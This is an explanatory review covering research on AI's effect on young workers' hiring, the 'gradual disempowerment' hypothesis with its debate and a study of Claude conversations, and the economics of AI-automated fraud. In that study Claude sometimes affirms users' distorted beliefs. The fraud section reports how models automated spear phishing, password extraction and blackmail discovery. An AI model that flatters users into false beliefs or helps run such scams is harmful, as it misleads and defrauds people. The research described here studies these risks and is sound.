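Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and since mid-2020 it has fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019, whereas a simple return to normal should have stopped in late 2022.

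The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The difference is in education, health care and public administration, where young workers' employment grew faster in exposed jobs in the survey data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore probably a better guide to private white-collar employers than to the economy as a whole.

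In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a shorter summary of the work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that improvements to their data made the estimates comparing workers within the same firm less stable. Such comparisons would otherwise be a good way to rule out trouble at particular employers as the explanation.

### Interest rates and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) use more than 238 million American job advertisements to argue that the decline in advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI began too early for AI to have caused it. Both work for Google, which sells AI. Advertisements for these occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, when the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider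 information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations and under 2% in the least exposed.

They also doubt that companies could have replaced staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's programming interface to businesses only in March 2023 and released a version with corporate data protection that August.

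Part of the concentration among young workers may be arithmetic. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody was hired or left for a year, the 22-to-25 group would shrink by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. The older groups would stay the same size because younger workers would age into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look as if it targets the young. This explains why a slowdown would affect young workers most, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations. The argument relies on interest rates to explain that.

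To test the interest rate explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to rate changes, and the estimated gap barely changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. Their more convincing argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet's data end in August 2025, and their timing argument is much stronger for 2022 and early 2023 than for the years since. Interest rates could well have started a decline that AI has since prolonged.

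### Remote work

Harvard economist David Deming also thinks the decline in junior hiring began about six months too early for AI to be the cause, but he blames remote work. He disagrees with Brynjolfsson on this point in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Managers may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely meet. The analysis did not find that AI explained the rise in young workers' unemployment.

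The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that language models can help with, so it is difficult to tell whether remote work or AI explains weaker hiring of juniors. Lambert and Schindler used data from job advertisements and online professional profiles, and found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring shrank considerably once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford copied this method as closely as they could with payroll records, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because the Stanford team identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a data company's classification of seniority.

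In the Stanford study, accounting for remote work reduced the main estimate only from 18 points to 15. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Remote work spread in 2020, when exposed occupations were doing unusually well, so if it caused the decline, it did so with a delay. Remote work and AI may also act together, since some research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

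### What unemployment figures can show

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. Unemployment should have risen if AI were shutting them out of work altogether. The study used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, and covered people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. It compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. The group's unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but haven't recently looked for one raised the rate by nearly two points,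 but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence linking unemployment to jobs that allow remote work.

These results conflict with the payroll figures less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's main results, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. The household survey is also small, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran their analysis on it, the results for narrow age and occupation groups were very noisy. A modest effect could go unnoticed, though a sudden crisis in graduate employment probably would not.

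Others point to a general slowdown. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young workers with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. That inference is weaker than it looks, because customer service and clerical jobs are exposed to AI and often don't require a degree. In the payroll data, young workers' employment also fell in the most exposed occupations that employ few graduates. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) notes that seasonal hiring of teenagers slowed even in sectors that AI barely touches. A general slowdown seems real, but it can't by itself explain a gap between occupations.

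### Canada and Denmark

Canadian evidence gives less support than US evidence to the idea that AI is responsible for weak youth hiring. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or increased separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4% before ChatGPT to 3.3% in 2026, while the rate in jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI fell from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring, one would expect a larger fall in the more vulnerable jobs.

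Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, suggests firms hired too many people then and have been correcting since. He also mentions American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration, which make it hard to isolate AI's effect in Canada.

The Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one. Workers in highly exposed occupations have faced a greater risk of unemployment since 2019, mainly because those without a job have had more trouble finding one. They have not lost or left jobs much more often than other workers. Because the comparison starts in 2019, it includes the pandemic and can't isolate the effect of generative AI.

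In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI's effect on individual earnings and hours was very close to zero. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. Young workers' employment also fell in Denmark, but the researchers' comparisons gave no evidence that AI was the cause. The study dates from 2025, so it can't show how the more capable agents of 2026 are affecting workers.

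### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, 4.5% below the expected 33.4 million. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have lasted, because growth about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before the pandemic would produce the same gap.

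Other figures in the report don't depend on a trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole was almost unchanged. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. A fall in white-collar jobs while other employment grows is harder to dismiss than a departure from a trend line, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

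Company announcements that blame AI for layoffs are even weaker evidence. A company may prefer saying it is modernising to admitting that it hired too many people or that sales are poor. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that firms use AI as a scapegoat and that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does their work. CityNews mentions that Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees in four countries while spending heavily on AI. Nobody could tell from the number of offers how many employees would leave or whether software would take over their work.

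Such counts can miss most of the effect as well as exaggerate it. If 15% of a firm's 1,000 employees leave in a year and the firm replaces none of them, it loses 150 jobs without a layoff. Human resources executives told researchers that AI has led more to merged roles and avoided hiring than to layoffs, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Layoffs may still be rising for some groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

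### The dispute over what comes next

Business leaders disagree as sharply as economists, and many of them have a commercial interest in AI. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes weak entry-level hiring to a labour market in which firms do little hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that whatever is causing the gap among young workers, "it's not going away." His group now publishes monthly figures for 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations.

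The combined evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some exposed American occupations. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the better-controlled estimates are well below 19%. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might give a clearer answer, but firms choose whether to adopt, and those already planning to shrink may be especially interested in AI. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, even if it can't yet.

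Cutting junior hiring could cause later harm that present figures don't capture. In the Stanford study, employment of experienced workers grew fastest in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, which people usually acquire by first holding a junior job. A single firm that stops training beginners can hire experienced staff from its competitors. If most firms stop training them, the supply of experienced staff eventually shrinks, even if AI never becomes able to do their work.

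## Could wide reliance on AI slowly remove human influence over institutions?

A job gives a person some influence as well as an income. Employers have to offer terms that workers will accept, governments need the taxes that workers pay, and a soldier or a clerk can refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people depend on this influence more than they realise and would lose it if AI did their work. On this hypothesis, humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

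The argument consists of six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
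4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to markets and governments as well as AI. Their claim about dependence on human work is the most original of the six and the hardest to test, because nobody has seen an economy or a state that ran without it. They point out that even regimes that seized property and committed genocide needed people to work for them, which left those people some influence.

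### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and the customer's money usually comes from a job too. If AI did all these jobs, the coffee might be cheaper to make, but firms would have less reason to make it for people with no wages. Workers would also lose the ability to strike, and an industry that now struggles to recruit because people find it repugnant could use AI instead.

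Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to rely more on AI, even if their managers would rather not. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose business to a faster rival. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while AI has few equivalent costs. And if firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to teach or learn it, which leaves fewer capable people and strengthens the case for using AI. The fall in junior hiring in some American occupations may be an early example, although economists dispute its cause.

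Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe people staying well off but controlling a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if people's spending starts at 70% of the economy and doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, its share falls to 7%. People would live better than before, but most firms would earn their money in other ways, such as building data centres for other firms' AI.

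In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI operations might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Some goods, such as entertainment, could still be abundant.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This limit exists only because ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could survive because models reproduce it easily, even if it hurt everyone who believed it. Ideas might also change faster than societies could learn to resist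 the dangerous ones.

Their early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The example is also weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because people found Sydney entertaining and spread the story.

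"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and in some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, but those cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would produce culture mainly for one another, and people would no longer be able to understand it or benefit from it.

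### The state

Governments need citizens for taxes, soldiers and administration. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make states more responsive, for instance by giving rulers a reason to educate workers and extend political rights. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens.

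The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is. Rentier income, such as oil revenue, may help unaccountable rulers stay that way without making accountable governments less accountable. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff the police, the courts and the oil industry, so its example does not show what happens when a state no longer needs people to do this work.

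Security forces matter most here. Rulers today cannot treat the police, the army or the communities that soldiers come from too badly, because soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that constraint. AI might also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could not follow them without AI help.

In relative disempowerment, citizens still vote and may even have less crime and better services, but their votes have little effect on what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, officials come to treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk, and gradually remove them.

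### How one loss leads to another

The three systems can correct each other, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm from one system to another. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both politicians and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could do the same to speed up its adoption, then use the extra profits to buy more influence.

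Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If most people lost their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it. A government that regulated AI-made culture to protect people would gain power over what they read and hear.

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has no central authority that could hand over control in one decision, so people would lose it through many local decisions to delegate to AI, which are often rational individually.

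### How much today's models could do

Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment could happen as AI improves gradually, without any sudden jump in capability. This does not mean that today's models would be enough. The main cause they describe is machines that outcompete people in almost every role, which today's models do not do.

Wider use of existing models could still produce the early steps toward losing human influence over institutions. An agency could replace clerks who might have questioned an order with AI. Legislators could vote on AI-drafted bills they had not read closely, and readers could get most of their news from AI summaries. Young people could stop learning skills they expect AI to replace.

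The later steps require much better AI and, in some cases, robots. Governments could not ignore workers while they depended on workers' taxes, and a ruler would still need loyal soldiers while people did most of the policing. People's influence may also fall more slowly than their share of the work. For example, if AI handled 90% of a hospital's paperwork, a nurses' strike would still close its wards. By the fixed-model test, partial loss of influence is therefore a scale-driven risk, while absolute disempowerment is mostly capability-driven.

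### Wages when tasks have no upper limit

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models one way the economic part of the argument could fail. In the model, AI can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises over time. Whether wages collapse depends largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

Suppose task difficulty has no upper bound, and each tenfold rise in the maximum difficulty AI can handle halves the share of tasks it cannot do. People still do 12.5% of tasks after three such rises and about 0.1% after ten, and their share never reaches zero. If the hardest task is only 100,000 times as difficult as the hardest AI can handle today, their share reaches zero after five rises. Korinek and Suh base this bounded case on the finite computing capacity of the human brain.

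Korinek summarises the resulting scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In "business as usual", task complexity has no upper limit and the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate. In two others, the limit is finite and AI can do every task within 20 years or within five. Wages may hold up in the first scenario, but Korinek warns that they can fall even there if automation moves too quickly. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a curve, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, that shows wages growing for a while and then collapsing before automation is complete.

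The unbounded case could mean that some work remains human because people insist on a human judge or priest, however well a machine could do the job. A requirement for human judges would also preserve some human influence over the state. The unbounded case seems unlikely if it means that human brains can solve problems of unlimited difficulty.

Steady wages would protect people more from absolute disempowerment than from relative disempowerment. In the hypothetical economy with 100 workers and 20,000 chips, each worker still earned $100 a day, but together they received only 1% of national income.

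### Would leaders lose power too?

The other 99% in that example went to the owners of the chips. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post he describes as rough notes, that those owners will by default be people. Humans as a whole would then lose nothing, though a few of them would end up with nearly everything. Even if AI systems earned wages, firms could add copies until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.

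Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture and the state. Even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, their choices still determine what sells if they have the money. People who choose material that helps them flourish will visibly do better than people who become addicted to screens, and others will copy them. Davidson accepts that leaders who no longer need citizens' work may neglect their interests. But he finds it hard to see how the leaders themselves could lose power unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and the group would be small enough to agree on a way out. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned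 AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that his scenario does not require misaligned AI, if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves. He also doubts that ownership would protect people for long. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson replied that this is already true, so he did not see why it would matter more in Kulveit's scenario. Another participant answered that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

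Kulveit objected that consumers' preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of it shapes what people want. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who have little money but run anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that those account holders are independent people, whereas the AI systems that produce culture would be owned by people.

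They disagree about the state mainly over whose instructions government AI would follow. Kulveit expects it to serve the institution. The officials nominally in charge might then become like the British king, who cannot freely spend the taxes collected in his name. If government AI instead obeyed the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why leaders would not notice and change the AI's instructions. Another commenter doubted the comparison because English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a slow drift.

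Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete across rival countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful systems lose sales. People come to think it acceptable for AI to use resources for its own purposes, and politicians adopt ideas that justify the race. Nobody sees enough immediate danger to stop, and the few who object control too little wealth to have much influence. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it a smaller danger than AI that deliberately seeks power.

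Other guesses are far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. Neither number comes from a model or a dataset, so the gap between them mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the risk.

Davidson is probably right that *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how ordinary citizens would lose influence much better than it explains how presidents and chief executives would. Whether leaders keep their influence may make little difference to most people, who would have little influence either way. It matters more for whether anyone could reverse the process, because a small group that still controls the AI could decide to share power again, or be forced to.

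Davidson also thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow problem will be easier to understand and fix once it has started. That is reasonable for unemployment, which governments measure every month, but less convincing for influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that nobody notices before people have given up their authority.

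### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to both gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. In both, society slides towards catastrophe while people mostly watch. But textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Jedlička suspects that skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

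He expects AI to create groups with opposed interests. Employees of AI companies and of firms that depend on them would defend further expansion, while people who lost jobs or autonomy would fight it. The effects would also differ by country. The European Union, with its stronger labour protection, may cope better than the United States, and the Chinese government can control both deployment and public discussion. He therefore thinks a single, worldwide loss of influence is less likely than a mixture of restrictions, conflicts and reversals.

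People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting a technological one. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could likewise lead people to restrict it before it does what they fear, though expecting a technological singularity might also encourage investors and governments to speed up AI development.

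This is a good reason to doubt that the change would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt the outcome. Jedlička says the impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and Britain industrialised anyway. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that governments may emerge stronger from revolts they suppress. Kulveit and colleagues would add that strikes and uprisings work because rulers and employers need people, and AI would remove that need. Resistance therefore has the best chance while hospitals, power stations and armies still depend on human staff, as they all do today.

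### Measuring disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement so far, and it concerns individuals and their chatbots. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the study came out, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

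They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one of their examples, a resident who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a comment for a public consultation. If the draft misrepresents her view and she submits it, she loses some influence even though she understood the facts and knew what she wanted.

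A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They counted a conversation as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them, or if the user left moral judgements or many personal decisions to Claude. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote.

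Sharma and colleagues converted two of their rates into daily counts by assuming 100 million conversations a day, which they consider conservative for a popular chatbot. The other two rates can be converted the same way.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Conversations a day out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
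| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

The first row would come to about 28 million conversations a year, but from fewer people, since one user may return every day. A tester who read 100 conversations would probably find no such case.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as lower bounds, because few users return to the same conversation to report regret. But classification errors can inflate the rates of rare events. If the grader wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the figure for severe distortion of beliefs. More than 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale, which is too loose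 a test to rule this out. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use. In the cases of distorted belief, Claude rarely invented falsehoods. More often it agreed with what the user already believed, and the user then built on its agreement.

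The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but more vulnerable people may also have started rating conversations, or users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who trained a model simply to please users might make the problem worse. In a separate test, though, one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, neither encouraged nor discouraged such responses much.

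The study provides little evidence about institutions, since someone who breaks up with a partner on Claude's advice can still vote, work and protest. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts what those teams produce, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. Whether such distortions add up probably depends on whether they point in the same direction. For example, 18,000 comments on a public consultation might change how a country is governed if the same model had tilted them all the same way, whereas 18,000 messages a day that people regret sending to former partners would not.

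### What would count as evidence

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes ways to measure human influence over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, researchers could track labour's share of income, the share of output produced by AI, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they could track how much widely read material people still create. For the state, they could track the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces.

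These measures would show how much people rely on AI, but the hypothesis requires more than reliance. A government office may use AI for every letter and still do what voters want. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, automation counts as an existential threat only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it.

The most informative evidence would therefore come from attempts to change course. Suppose a welfare agency that has used AI for ten years decides to return decisions to human staff. If it can do so at moderate cost, it has not lost control. If nobody remembers how to judge a claim, the supplier holds the records, and the budget no longer covers salaries, officials have formal authority they cannot use. A few such failures might reflect problems specific to those agencies. Failures across many countries and sectors,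 especially where voters had clearly asked for the change, would support the hypothesis.

Falling wages would also support the economic part of the argument, particularly if governments cut services or rights as they relied less on taxes from workers. The hypothesis would look weaker if wages held up while automation spread, if unions and legislatures repeatedly won lasting limits on AI, or if governments funded mainly by AI companies stayed as responsive to their citizens as other governments. Evidence that a few owners were gaining power would fit both Kulveit's account and Davidson's. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to find out whether those owners could still overrule their own systems when doing so was expensive.

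Very little of this evidence exists yet. American payroll records show an employment shortfall among some young workers but no general loss of jobs, and the Claude study covers private conversations over a single week. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. Studies that follow the same institutions for years could begin to answer both questions, but they would need to start while comparable institutions still rely on people.

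## How does cheap automation change fraud?

Fraud is easier to measure than loss of influence over institutions, because people can count victims, payments and complaints. Scammers have long been able to send a million identical emails for almost nothing, but they needed staff to talk with everyone who replied. Language models make those conversations cheap too. In experiments, models from 2024 and 2025 could do much of this work, but Americans who report losses to the authorities still seldom mention AI.

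### Attacks that scale

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) sorts financially motivated attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. One example is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In a non-scalable attack, every target takes some work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Herley put spear phishing, which uses research about the recipient to write a convincing message, in this group. Some frauds start out scalable and become non-scalable. The Nigerian prince letter goes out to a huge list, but then somebody has to write back to the people who answer.

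An attack makes money only if the average takings exceed the cost of everything the attacker has to do, including moving the money out of reach. For a scam call, the condition is

*p* × *G* > *c* + *m*,

where *p* is the chance that a call ends in a payment, *G* is the size of the payment, *c* is the cost of the call, and *m* is the cost of moving the money, averaged over all calls. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 call in 1,000 brings in $500, so the average call is worth $0.50. A human caller who costs $2 a call loses money. Software that costs $0.05 a call makes 45 cents. If moving the money uses up a fifth of the takings, or 10 cents a call, the software still makes 35 cents.

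Cheaper calls also make many more people worth calling. With $400 left from each payment, a human caller breaks even at 1 success in 200 calls and the software at 1 in 8,000. If 1 person in 8,000 would fall for the scam, a gang that pays callers can break even only by targeting people with some trait, such as age, that is 40 times as common among those who would fall for it as among everyone else. Herley shows that such traits are hard to find, partly because an attacker needs many victims to learn what victims have in common. A gang with the software can break even by calling everybody, which wastes the time of 7,999 people for each victim.

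People who reply but never pay take up much of a scammer's time. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that an absurd letter puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends hours only on likely victims. If a model can write the replies for a fraction of a cent, the scammer can send a believable letter and keep talking to people who have doubts.

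### Tailored attacks on ordinary people

Most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who spends effort on each target needs targets worth much more than average, and few people are. Ordinary users therefore mostly face crude mass attacks.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue that language models could end this protection. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), they describe the value of an attack as

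value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack.

Finding a flaw in software is expensive, so criminals prefer programs with millions of users, even though these are the best defended. Suppose each victim yields $1. An attacker won't spend $50,000 on skilled labour to attack a program with 10,000 users, because the attack would bring in at most $10,000. If a model finds an easy flaw for $1,000, the same attack makes up to $9,000.

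Models could also raise the profit per victim. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, attack everyone the same way because studying each computer is impractical. Carlini and colleagues tested what a model could add, using half a million old emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. A language model found more than 600 passwords, over 95% of them correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, just under 70% of them correct. Without human help, a model also found signs of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

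The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues say some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use in 2025, but they expect that to change as prices fall. They priced small models that developers sold at low prices, not the most capable models available.

Unreliable models are more useful to criminals than to honest firms. Carlini and colleagues point out that if one attempted theft in ten fails because the model made something up, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the income. An insurer whose software made up facts in one claim out of ten would have to stop using it.

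### Phishing experiments

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of automated spear phishing, run on 101 volunteers. The software used GPT-4o to research each person online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. Both were among the best models of 2024. The researchers counted how many volunteers clicked the link.

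| Email | Share who clicked | Human time per email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes (assumed) |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes (assumed) |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute (assumed) |
| Written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The participants were mostly at universities and had agreed to receive what they thought was targeted marketing, so they were probably more likely to click than strangers would be. The human experts sent the same text to everyone in their group, while the software wrote a separate email for each person. The experiment therefore compares AI-written personal emails with a good general email rather than with an expert's best work on one target.

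Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that a payment is worth $136. An AI-written email would bring in about $1.72 and cost 14 cents, of which 5 cents is for computing and sending and 9 cents is for a minute of work at the average Russian wage. An expert's email would bring in about the same, but the half hour of work would cost $2.74 at the same wage. Automated phishing would break even at about 10,200 targets, after covering the estimated $16,120 cost of building the software.

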